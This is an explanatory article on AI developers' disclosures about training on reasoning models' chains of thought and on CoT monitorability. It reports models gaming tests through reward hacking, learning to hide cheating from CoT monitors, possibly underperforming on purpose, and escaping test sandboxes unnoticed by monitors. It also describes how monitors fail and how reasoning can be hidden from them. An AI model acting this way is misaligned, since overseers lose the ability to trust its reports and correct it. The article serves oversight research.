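# What AI developers disclose about training on their models' chains of thought

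## What does it mean to train against a chain of thought?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Given a faulty program, for example, it restates the problem, tries an approach, drops it and tries another. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought (CoT), or a reasoning trace. Many products show users a summary of it, while the developer keeps the full text, called the raw CoT.

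Developers monitor a model's chain of thought (CoT) because it often contains what the answer leaves out. The reader is usually a second model, called a CoT monitor, which flags suspicious passages so that people or software can block the action or look into it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives examples of misbehavior caught this way, such as subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users, and giving up when a problem was too hard. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers, gives two reasons why monitoring works. Hard tasks take more steps in sequence than the network can carry out while computing a single word, so the CoT has to serve as working memory. On easier tasks, models tend to write their reasoning down anyway, sometimes as openly as "Let's hack", but this habit can change.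 Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the CoT what a model is doing or intends. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, expresses "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. It makes only the weaker claim that if a topic is missing from the text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

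Training against a chain of thought (CoT) means training in which what the CoT says can change the reward, the score the model learns from. Such training can teach the model to tidy up its CoT, whether or not the developer intends it, and that makes the CoT less useful to a monitor.

### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a neural network on an enormous body of text, teaching it to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a worked solution, but it doesn't consistently reason before answering. Developers teach it to do so through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce, token by token, examples that contain a question, a passage of reasoning and an answer. People or other models write the reasoning in these examples, and developers don't score the model's own reasoning at this stage.

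Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model now makes its own attempts at tasks, and a grader scores each attempt. The score determines the reward, and an attempt together with its reward is called an episode. For a programming task, the grader can be a set of tests that run the code. For an essay or a piece of advice, it is usually another model trained to predict what people prefer. Over very many episodes, training adjusts the network to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. In practice, developers repeat and mix these stages.

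Yan and Hewitt (2026) describe the RL step in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The model receives a query q, writes a chain of thought c, and then writes an output o that depends on both. The reward, r(q, o), depends only on the query and the output. In their experiments, the model attempted each query eight times, and each attempt's "advantage" was its reward minus the average reward of the eight. Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

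The tokens of the CoT are among them. So RL reshapes the reasoning even when the grader never receives a word of it: lines of thought that lead to rewarded answers spread, and the others fade. Korbak and colleagues compare the CoT in this set-up to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to the final answer. It follows that no developer of a reasoning model can truthfully say that training leaves the CoT alone. What a developer can say is which of two forms the reward took (both leave out the query, for brevity):

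R(output) or R(output, CoT)

Two attempts with the same output always earn the same reward under R(output), but they can earn different rewards under R(output, CoT) if their reasoning differs. Researchers who study R(output, CoT) often build it by adding a reward based on the CoT to a reward based on the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), for instance, compares a task reward alone with a task reward plus a reward from a CoT monitor.

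### One coding problem, two graders

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes the best-known example, in which one model read another's CoT during coding tasks to look for reward hacking. Reward hacking means collecting the reward through a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. In a hypothetical case, a model makes four attempts to write a function that passes ten tests. The first grader runs the tests and gives 1 point if all ten pass. The second grader does the same but also reads the reasoning, and takes the point away if it finds a plan to cheat.

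| Attempt | Code | Chain of thought | First grader: reward (advantage) | Second grader: reward (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solves the problem | Works through the problem | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.5) |
| B | Looks up the ten expected answers in a list | States the plan to fool the tests | 1 (+0.25) | 0 (−0.5) |
| C | Same as B | Never mentions the plan | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.5) |
| D | Fails the tests | Works through the problem | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.5) |

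The first grader scores both cheating attempts as high as the honest solution because the tests don't catch the cheating. But it gives open and silent cheating the same reward, and anyone who reads attempt B learns that the tests are flawed.

The second grader turns the open cheat from a success into a failure and doubles the advantage of the silent cheat. A model under this pressure can respond by cheating less or by writing less about it, and the grader cannot tell which has happened because attempts A and C look equally clean to it. Researchers call it obfuscation when a model keeps misbehaving but its CoT stops showing it. How often this happens is an empirical question, though OpenAI reported early on that penalising "bad thoughts" mostly taught its model to hide its intent.

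A developer could instead use a grader that inspects the code and penalises B and C alike if it recognises the list of answers. The reward would still be R(output). But someone has to know about the trick first, and reading the CoT is one of the better ways to find out.

### How training reaches the reasoning

Attempt B applies direct pressure, because its effect on the CoT comes from scoring the CoT itself. Pressure is indirect when it comes from training aimed at something else, such as the final answer. Korbak and colleagues make this distinction, and most routes are clearly either direct or indirect.

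A grader puts direct pressure on the chain of thought if it penalises stated intentions or marks down offensive or alarming content in the reasoning. Developers have legitimate reasons to use such graders. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that supervising the reasoning might make models think in safer ways and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They call for research on the trade-off rather than a ban.

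A grader can also receive the CoT by accident, for example when a bug passes it the whole transcript instead of only the answer. This is CoT exposure. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to the CoT in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's RL episodes. Exposure does not by itself mean that the reward changed. If the code runs a set of tests and ignores the CoT, the reward is still effectively R(output). But if the grader is a language model, a confession in the CoT may well affect the score it gives, which would put direct pressure on the CoT even if the developer did not intend it.

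To test whether seeing the CoT affects a grader's scores, a developer can take a random sample of episodes, change only the CoT in each, and check whether the scores change. The safety research organisation Redwood Research describes this test in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Graders that are themselves models give somewhat different scores from one run to the next, which limits what the test can detect. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, about a similar accident at OpenAI, Redwood Research says that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree in 3% of cases even if neither receives the CoT. A 1% effect of exposure would be undetectable amid that variation. It could still matter, because the training runs are huge and the effect might be concentrated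 in the rare episodes in which a model mentions a goal it should not have. A developer's report that it found no change in scores therefore does not establish that exposure had no effect on them.

Rewards for format, language or length are also direct pressure, even though developers don't adopt them to hide anything. A developer may want reasoning that stays in one language or costs less to produce. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists the usual ways to shorten reasoning, including fine-tuning on compressed traces and RL that rewards efficiency. A length penalty is hard to classify under any definition because it counts the CoT's tokens but ignores their meaning. One could argue that the CoT's content never enters the reward, but the formula is plainly R(output, CoT). A length penalty can also make a model harder to monitor, since a model that must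 be brief may drop the step a monitor needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the preceding GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its CoTs were shorter and often omitted or weakened the evidence, though something other than a length penalty may have shortened them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can put pressure on the CoT through the choice of examples, though this is easy to overlook because SFT uses no reward. If staff or a filter discard reasoning that looks muddled or contains a plan to cheat, and the model learns to imitate the rest, the effect is close to giving a reward of 1 to the texts they kept and 0 to the others. It makes sense to class this pressure as direct if the examples are selected by their CoT, and indirect if they are selected only by their answers. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which teaches models to reason about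 written safety rules, begins with fine-tuning on a chosen kind of reasoning. It is unsettled how much this matters. A commenter on Redwood Research's review worried that SFT could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the examples came from a perfectly monitorable source, but guessed that the effect is small as long as SFT comes before RL.

The examples often come from an earlier model. Training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another is called distillation, and the new model picks up the earlier one's habits, so pressure on the earlier model's CoTs reaches the new model indirectly. Anthropic says in a footnote that Claude Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that "did have some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning. A developer can thus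 stop scoring CoTs altogether and still pass on the effects of past scoring to new models.

The last major route, spillover, puts indirect pressure on the CoT and can occur even under a strict R(output), when the grader never sees the CoT. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two mechanisms. Conditional spillover occurs when, for example, a grader penalises every answer that mentions cheating. Reasoning that mentions cheating tends to lead to such answers, so the penalty also falls on that reasoning. Parametric spillover occurs because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so what the model learns about one generalises to the other. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that something like spillover has influenced Anthropic's models more than the accidents did, because those models do not separate thinking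 from answering very sharply and sometimes do their thinking in the answer.

Training can also affect the CoT by even less direct routes. If the people who rate a model's answers can also read its reasoning, a reward model trained on their ratings may learn their preferences about reasoning, and can then shape later training without ever receiving a CoT. If a monitor finds cheating in the CoT and staff repair the task that allowed it, the cheats that survive into later training runs are those the CoT did not reveal. Korbak and colleagues call this evolutionary pressure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar and Bakker, 2026) adds generalisation from synthetic documents, in which a model picks up a way of reasoning from artificial texts it trained on. A badly specified reward may be enough by itself. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, no grader received the CoT, but a monitor that read it flagged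 only 18% of the cheating attempts, because the models kept reasoning about the task as stated while their outputs did what was rewarded.

### Why the question has no single answer

Suppose a developer grades coding tasks by tests alone, adds a small reward for brevity, and fine-tunes on transcripts from last year's model after removing the disturbing ones. The developer trains against the CoT if the term covers training on any property of the reasoning, but not if it covers only punishing bad thoughts during RL. An employee who knows only about the coding graders might say in good faith that the company doesn't train against the CoT, while a colleague who prepares the fine-tuning data might say that it does.

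Much of what developers have said on the subject appears in system cards, the reports they publish with a model on its training, testing and risks. These reports are mostly about testing. Anthropic introduces its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 as an account of evaluations made before release. Training is covered more briefly. In the data and training section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI explains in general terms that its models learn through RL to think before they answer, but does not mention what the graders could see. Developers also amend cards after publication. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in its first month, and Anthropic (2025) recorded its practice of "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought" in a December 5, 2025 amendment to the Claude Opus 4.5 card.

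A developer's claim that it did not train on the chain of thought cannot be literally true of a reasoning model, since supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both train on it. The charitable reading is that no reward depended on the chain of thought, but readers have to infer this, and to guess whether the claim also covers filtered examples or a length penalty. OpenAI words its own policy more carefully, saying that it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure directly" on chains of thought. That wording is compatible with weak, indirect or accidental pressure.

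Anthropic's risk report of April 2026 comes closer to a usable answer. It states that the company does not train against monitoring based on the CoT or on activations, "with two exceptions": filters with access to the CoT had screened some of the fine-tuning data, and the technical error had exposed reasoning to reward code. It also mentions inheritance from older models and possible indirect effects through generalisation, and says Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. But it says only that the company does not "generally" train models in ways that would directly reward reasoning for appearing in any particular way, which does not rule out a reward for length or format in some part of the training.

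## Does such training make the reasoning less trustworthy?

Suppose a coding task gives 1 point when the tests pass, and a grader that reads the CoT subtracts 0.5 if it finds a stated intention to cheat. A cheat that passes the tests scores 0.5 if the model states its intention in the CoT and 1 if it doesn't. An honest attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. On hard problems where honest attempts succeed only one time in five, they average 0.2, less than either kind of cheating.

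Raising the penalty to 0.9 reduces the reward for the open cheat to 0.1, which is less than the reward for honest work. The silent cheat still earns 1, whatever the size of the penalty.

Incentives alone don't determine what a model learns, because RL can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. If a model nearly always writes down its plan before carrying it out, it will rarely cheat without writing that down, so RL will have little hidden cheating to reinforce. The penalty may then push the model towards honest work at first, but experiments are needed to find out how long that lasts.

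### OpenAI's 2025 experiment

Much of the concern comes from work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They first monitored a frontier model during training, then trained a less advanced model with the monitor's output as part of the reward.

The frontier model, OpenAI's most capable at the time, had to add features to existing code so that all the unit tests (automatic checks) passed. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, checked its attempts for cheating. During training, the frontier model found two tricks that worked in nearly every task, one that ended the test run early and one that caused tests to be skipped. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew which attempts had used them. GPT-4o caught 60% of these cheats when it was given only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it was also given the CoT. The gap was wider for the trick that ended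 the test run early, at 40% against 93%.

Those figures cover only cheats already known to Baker and colleagues, who acknowledge that they and the monitor may both have missed many others. Still, the comparison gives an idea of what a developer stands to lose if the CoT stops being informative.

For the second part, the researchers built tasks that were easy to cheat on. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed all the tests as edited but failed some of the original ones. Under an ordinary reward for passing tests, cheating rose steadily and was explicit in the CoT. A monitor that read only the CoT caught nearly every case.

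The researchers then added the monitor to the reward. Early in training, this made the model more capable, and it cheated no more than the model trained without the penalty. Later, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its CoT looked harmless and the monitor no longer caught the cheating. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to pay a "monitorability tax" by accepting somewhat weaker or more expensive models to keep strong pressure off the CoT.

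This is good evidence that obfuscation can happen, but weaker evidence about how often it happens in practice, because the model was not a frontier model, the tasks invited cheating, and the measure of cheating missed other methods, such as writing the expected answers into the code. The experiment also doesn't establish how much pressure is too much in general. Light or brief pressure might leave a model in the early, harmless phase. That would fit with OpenAI's later finding of no clear loss of monitorability in released models whose CoTs it had accidentally graded. Redwood Research considered that finding mostly but not entirely reassuring.

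### How researchers score monitorability

To say whether training has made a model harder to monitor, one needs a score. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced one, together with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, calls it g-mean² and defines it as a product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with a given property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without that property that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating attempts and doesn't flag 90% of honest ones scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25.

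The evaluations take three forms. In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to find evidence in the CoT that the change affected the answer. In a process test, the model works on a problem with only a few routes to a solution, and the monitor has to tell which one it took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something about the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether the code games its tests.

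By these measures, most frontier reasoning models of late 2025 were fairly monitorable. Reading the CoT worked better than reading only actions and answers in almost every setting, and models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. Weak spots included a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low. Asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", also made it easier to monitor. Most of the gain came from the CoT the model wrote before answering, and much less from the answer itself. OpenAI takes this to mean that models are less forthcoming with users than in their own reasoning.

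OpenAI also tracked the score through two of its frontier RL runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. The rise is consistent with *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), whose subtitle states that RL with checkable answers "spontaneously aligns reasoning". OpenAI argues that RL should be benign because it teaches the model to treat the CoT as a private space, where nobody punishes it for what it thinks. The finding therefore concerns ordinary RL, in which the reward depends on the output, and doesn't show how a frontier model would respond to a penalty on its thoughts. It also rests on only two runs, and OpenAI left open whether much larger ones would do harm.

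Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a hundredfold, then gave them all the same RL tasks. A larger network does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning internally and less in its written chain of thought. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes was far from the trend.

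In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a correction for intervention tests in which random variation obscures the intervention's effect. Outsiders can now run many of the same tests if they have access to a model's raw CoT.

### A reward that made reasoning more informative

Rewarding the CoT can presumably make it better as well as worse. Anwar and Bakker say that earlier attempts to reward models directly for being easy to monitor had brought small and inconsistent gains. In their October 2026 paper, they try a reward based on how much the CoT reveals about the output that follows it, which requires no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

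The model makes several attempts at the same query q. For an attempt with chain of thought c and output o, the reward is, apart from a division by the length of the output:

log P(o given q and c) − log [average of P(o given q and c′) over the chains of thought c′ of all the attempts]

P is the probability that the model assigns to that output. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own CoT than after a typical CoT for the same query. Suppose a model makes three honest attempts at a coding problem and one that cheats. If the cheat's CoT states the plan, the cheating program might have a probability of 0.8 after that CoT and 0.04 after each of the others. The average is then 0.23 and the reward about 1.25. If the cheat's CoT reads just like the honest ones, the program is about equally likely after all four, so the silent cheat gets a lower reward, close to 0. Real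 probabilities are far smaller, but the comparison works the same way.

Anwar and Bakker add two safeguards. They cap the reward for CoTs that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative three quarters. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given CoT. Without this penalty, a model could score well by inventing a private code in which an innocuous phrase reliably comes before a cheat.

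They tried the method on three models whose CoTs earlier training had damaged. The first was the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of training that rewarded short reasoning. Another model rated each CoT from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. The table gives the average ratings before and after the training that shortened the CoTs, how much of the loss in ratings the new training recovered, and how much of the reduction in length remained.

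| Test | Before shortening | After shortening | Loss recovered | Savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The damage was modest to begin with. It is nonetheless direct evidence that a length reward takes something away from a monitor.

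The second model comes closer to the original worry. The researchers had trained this small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass the visible tests of coding tasks while evading a CoT monitor. Before the new training, a monitor caught 1.4% of its cheats. Afterward, it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9% of non-cheating attempts. Longer reasoning explains little of the gain, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheats by a control model that Anwar and Bakker rewarded simply for writing more.

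Leaving out the safeguard against private codes raised the share of cheats caught to 54.5%, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 20.1%. By OpenAI's g-mean² metric, that version is more monitorable, scoring about 0.44 against 0.36. But it would be worse to use if cheating is rare. Among 1,000 attempts that include 10 cheats, it would catch one or two more cheats but raise about 160 more false alarms. Readers could miss a difference like this if a system card gives only a single monitorability score.

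Anwar and Bakker report that the third model, which had become less monitorable after fine-tuning on synthetic documents, also improved. They write in their abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which seems generous given the result on AIME and a small model for which more than 60% of cheats still went undetected. The method also improved the prediction of unsafe behaviour in models whose monitorability had not been reduced beforehand.

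So direct pressure on the CoT doesn't always do harm; the effect depends on what the reward favours. This makes it harder to interpret a developer's plain yes or no about whether it trains on the content of its models' CoTs. A company that adopted this method would have to answer yes, even though the purpose was to make the CoTs easier to read. Anwar and Bakker recognise that such training might teach a model to produce reasoning that looks monitorable while it keeps the ability to conceal things. They found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its CoT in the one test they report on this, but no training objective can guarantee that outcome.

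Nobody has reported trying the idea on a frontier model. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a second paper from the same month, compares several ways of training for monitorability, using models with 4 to 24 billion parameters.

### Losing monitorability without grading the reasoning

Apart from OpenAI's two frontier runs, the cases so far involved rewards that depend on the CoT in some way. But a developer can still end up with a model that is hard to monitor even if its graders never see the CoT.

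Training on the output could make the reasoning less trustworthy through spillover, which OpenAI's 2025 study lists as a possibility. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) counts such indirect effects among four threats to monitorability, along with direct pressure, drift away from readable English, and reasoning that never becomes text. There is little evidence of spillover in frontier models. Yan and Hewitt's experiments show that a badly specified reward can do serious damage even if no grader sees the CoT. OpenAI's two frontier runs suggest otherwise, but OpenAI measured only the overall change, so a loss from spillover could have gone unnoticed if something else in the training was improving the score.

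In another small experiment, *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) trained models to adopt a persona, which developers might plausibly do for harmless reasons. The models became less monitorable, even though the training used no badly specified reward and had nothing to do with concealment. One remedy the paper studied was prompting the models to be transparent.

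The fullest account of these other causes in frontier models is OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which examines pretraining, architecture, RL and data written by other models. The paper uses two proxies for monitorability rather than measuring it directly. No-CoT capability is how well a model does when it answers without writing any reasoning. CoT controllability is how well it follows instructions about what its reasoning should look like, such as to leave out a certain word.

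These stand-ins match the two reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for why CoT monitoring works: models need working memory, and they tend to write their reasoning down.

Wang and colleagues found that no-CoT capability rose as base models got better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes raised it further. They also found that RL and model-generated data could increase controllability. They call no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect measures, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale them up.

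Pretraining largely aims to lower a base model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text (lower is better). In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence from several sources that lower perplexity consistently goes with more capability without a chain of thought, and calls on every frontier developer to publish the relationship for its own models. This result is perhaps the most awkward one for developers because, if it is right, any better base model brings some loss of monitorability, which a promise about graders does nothing to prevent.

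The result for RL is newer and fits less well with earlier work. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". In March 2026 OpenAI found such results reassuring because controllability was low and fell with more post-training. By November Wang and colleagues had seen controllability rise during the RL of models in the class of GPT-6 Astra. They also found that models became more controllable when fine-tuned on the reasoning of a more controllable model, which supports the worry that distillation passes on bad reasoning habits.

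How much this matters depends on whether controllability predicts a loss of monitorability, since a model that can leave something out of its reasoning on request may not do so unasked. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls the connection an open question, though it cites one study in which more controllable models were more prone to obfuscation after training on documents about monitoring.

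### GPT-6 Astra

These concerns are no longer hypothetical. In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to follow. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that researchers use "depth" to mean how far a model can think in a single step of computation, before it has to write anything down.

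Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Such a network passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This adds depth without adding text, so the model can do more reasoning that a CoT monitor cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping the CoT interpretable. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he also warned against a race into unmonitorability.

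OpenAI confirmed in its system card that monitorability had dropped since GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on that card, adds that Astra was much better at working without a CoT and at controlling the one it wrote. According to the commentary, OpenAI denies that recurrent depth or any direct pressure on the CoT caused the drop, and says that monitorability declines as capability rises.

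That explanation is hard to assess from outside OpenAI. The November study found that some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability. OpenAI's denial can still be correct if the change in Astra contributed little, or if the drop came mainly from shorter and less candid CoTs. Testing this would require a model trained in the same way without recurrent depth, and only OpenAI could make that comparison. The commentary raises another possibility that it says OpenAI leaves out. Pretraining data now contains a good deal of text about AI companies reading their models' CoTs, and a model might learn from it that someone reads its CoTs. The small experiments with documents about monitoring make this plausible, though they don't show that it happened to Astra.

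If OpenAI's account is accurate, a developer could truthfully say that no grader saw the CoT during training, yet release a model whose CoT is a worse guide to its behaviour than the previous model's was. This is one reason some researchers want developers to disclose their architectures too.

### What the UK's tests found

Evidence about frontier models also comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests many of them before release. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might get worse. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

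*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before got past problems of about 6 minutes. The times are estimates of difficulty, but an increase of that size is hard to explain as measurement error. Astra can therefore solve a considerable range of problems without the written working that earlier models needed, though it may still write out its working when it is free to.

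AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled when the reasoning was tens of thousands of words long. The longest and most complicated tasks may therefore remain the easiest to monitor, which is somewhat reassuring because many of the most serious kinds of misbehaviour would need long planning. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions to omit something, and has no figures for how often they omit content in ordinary use.

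In a third test, models tried to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach and do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their CoT. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

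The 45% figure excludes episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its episodes across the whole test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in roughly one episode in six there. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

This monitor never saw a CoT, so the result can't show that Mythos 5.2 reasons less openly than earlier models. It does bear on the value of the CoT, because AISI's figures suggest that monitoring actions alone has become less reliable since 2025, when Baker and colleagues' monitor missed 40% of the known cheats without the CoT. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

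## What has OpenAI said?

OpenAI's best-known statement on the subject is its recommendation that developers avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models. It made this recommendation in March 2025, when it published Baker and colleagues' experiment. The recommendation did not describe how OpenAI had trained the models it was already selling.

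OpenAI has since made more specific statements, some about particular models and some about its policy. Small differences in wording change what each statement covers.

### Two open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open-weight reasoning models that anyone can download and run. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites OpenAI's own experiment and the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, then says that OpenAI "decided not to put any direct optimization pressure on the CoT" for either model.

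The word "any" makes this statement stronger than the March advice, which concerned only strong pressure, but the statement covers only two models. OpenAI says it taught them to reason using RL techniques similar to those it used for o3, one of its commercial models at the time, but it doesn't say whether the same decision applied to o3.

OpenAI warned that, as a result of this decision, the unrestricted CoTs could contain made-up claims and language that conflicts with its safety policies, and told developers to filter or summarise them before showing them to users. The warning is mild evidence for the statement, since a company that had trained its models to produce presentable reasoning would have less need to give one. Outsiders can also read the raw CoTs of both models, but they can't see the training, and a model could produce unpolished CoTs even if training had put some pressure on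 them.

The word "any" may be too strong, because OpenAI trained both models to work at three levels of effort, with longer CoTs at the higher levels. The card doesn't explain how. If the reward depended on length, it put direct pressure on the CoT in the sense of R(output, CoT), but OpenAI might instead have fine-tuned the models on examples of different lengths. Any penalty on long reasoning was probably light, at least at high effort, because gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem in a test of competition mathematics. OpenAI may not regard length as the kind of pressure it was disclaiming, which would be reasonable, but its statement doesn't make this clear.

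### The assurance about GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 later that month. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, evaluated it before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. Such a review is of little use if training has taught the model to keep plans to underperform or cheat out of its CoT. METR therefore asked OpenAI questions in what it called an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

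METR's report on GPT-5 includes two assurances from OpenAI about the model's chain of thought. OpenAI said that it put no direct pressure on GPT-5 during training "to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning", and that there was no particular reason to expect GPT-5's reasoning to be less monitorable "than METR would assume".

The first assurance rules out much less than the statement about gpt-oss, because it covers only pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI could have rewarded GPT-5 for keeping its CoT brief, staying in English or citing a safety rule without making the assurance false, even though all of these rewards put direct pressure on the CoT.

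"Pressure to hide" could also mean either the purpose of the training or its effect. The penalty in OpenAI's 2025 experiment was meant to reduce cheating but taught the model to conceal it. Almost any developer could give an assurance about purpose, since hardly any set out to teach a model concealment, but a developer would need to test for the effect before giving an assurance about it.

The second assurance is even harder to use because the sentence doesn't include METR's assumptions about the model's monitorability, so a reader who doesn't already know them can't compare GPT-5 with them.

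Lucas Sato of METR said that METR redacted further details and specific wording about the checklist from its public report, along with some longer extracts of reasoning. The published wording may therefore be less or more precise than what OpenAI told METR in private. Sato added that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. He also clarified that METR had evaluated gpt-5-thinking, and agreed that the report should have specified this.

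Critics thought the wording was open to abuse. They worried that a developer could publish a carefully phrased sentence that researchers would take to mean "no direct pressure on the CoT", when the developer meant only that it had not repeated the March 2025 experiment. One critic disagreed outright with the assurance, citing what was publicly known about OpenAI's methods. The wording also weakens the incentive to investigate. Finding out whether a new safety technique makes a model hide its reasoning takes a lot of work, and until someone does that work, a developer can say in good faith that it is aware of no pressure to obfuscate.

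Some people replied that OpenAI had still told outsiders more than its competitors had, and that if critics were harshest on the one company that answered, the others would learn to keep quiet. When Anthropic published its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn of 2025, neither it nor Google DeepMind nor xAI had said whether it trained its current models against the CoT. Anthropic addressed the question soon afterwards, in its card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Those who gave OpenAI credit for saying more still conceded that it had disclosed too little for outsiders to reach their own conclusions, which left them relying on fairly general assurances.

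The objection and the reply are compatible, since the objection is about what the sentence supports and the reply is about how much credit OpenAI deserves for it. The assurance is decent evidence that OpenAI did not deliberately penalize GPT-5 using a monitor for bad thoughts, but it is almost no evidence about length, format or the choice of fine-tuning examples.

### Deliberative alignment

The choice of examples matters because of deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in December 2024. It teaches a reasoning model to recall written safety rules and apply them before answering. OpenAI used it to train the gpt-oss models to refuse illicit requests, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and put system instructions ahead of a user's.

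Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's safe. In the first stage, OpenAI gives an existing reasoning model this request and the text of OpenAI's rules on theft. The model writes a CoT that works through the rules, perhaps noting that the owner hasn't agreed and that the rules call for a refusal, and then writes an answer. It does this for many requests. A second model, the judge, also has the rules and can see the CoT at this stage. It scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.

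OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the new model on the remaining request, CoT and answer. This trains the new model to recall the rules and reason about them when they are not in the prompt.

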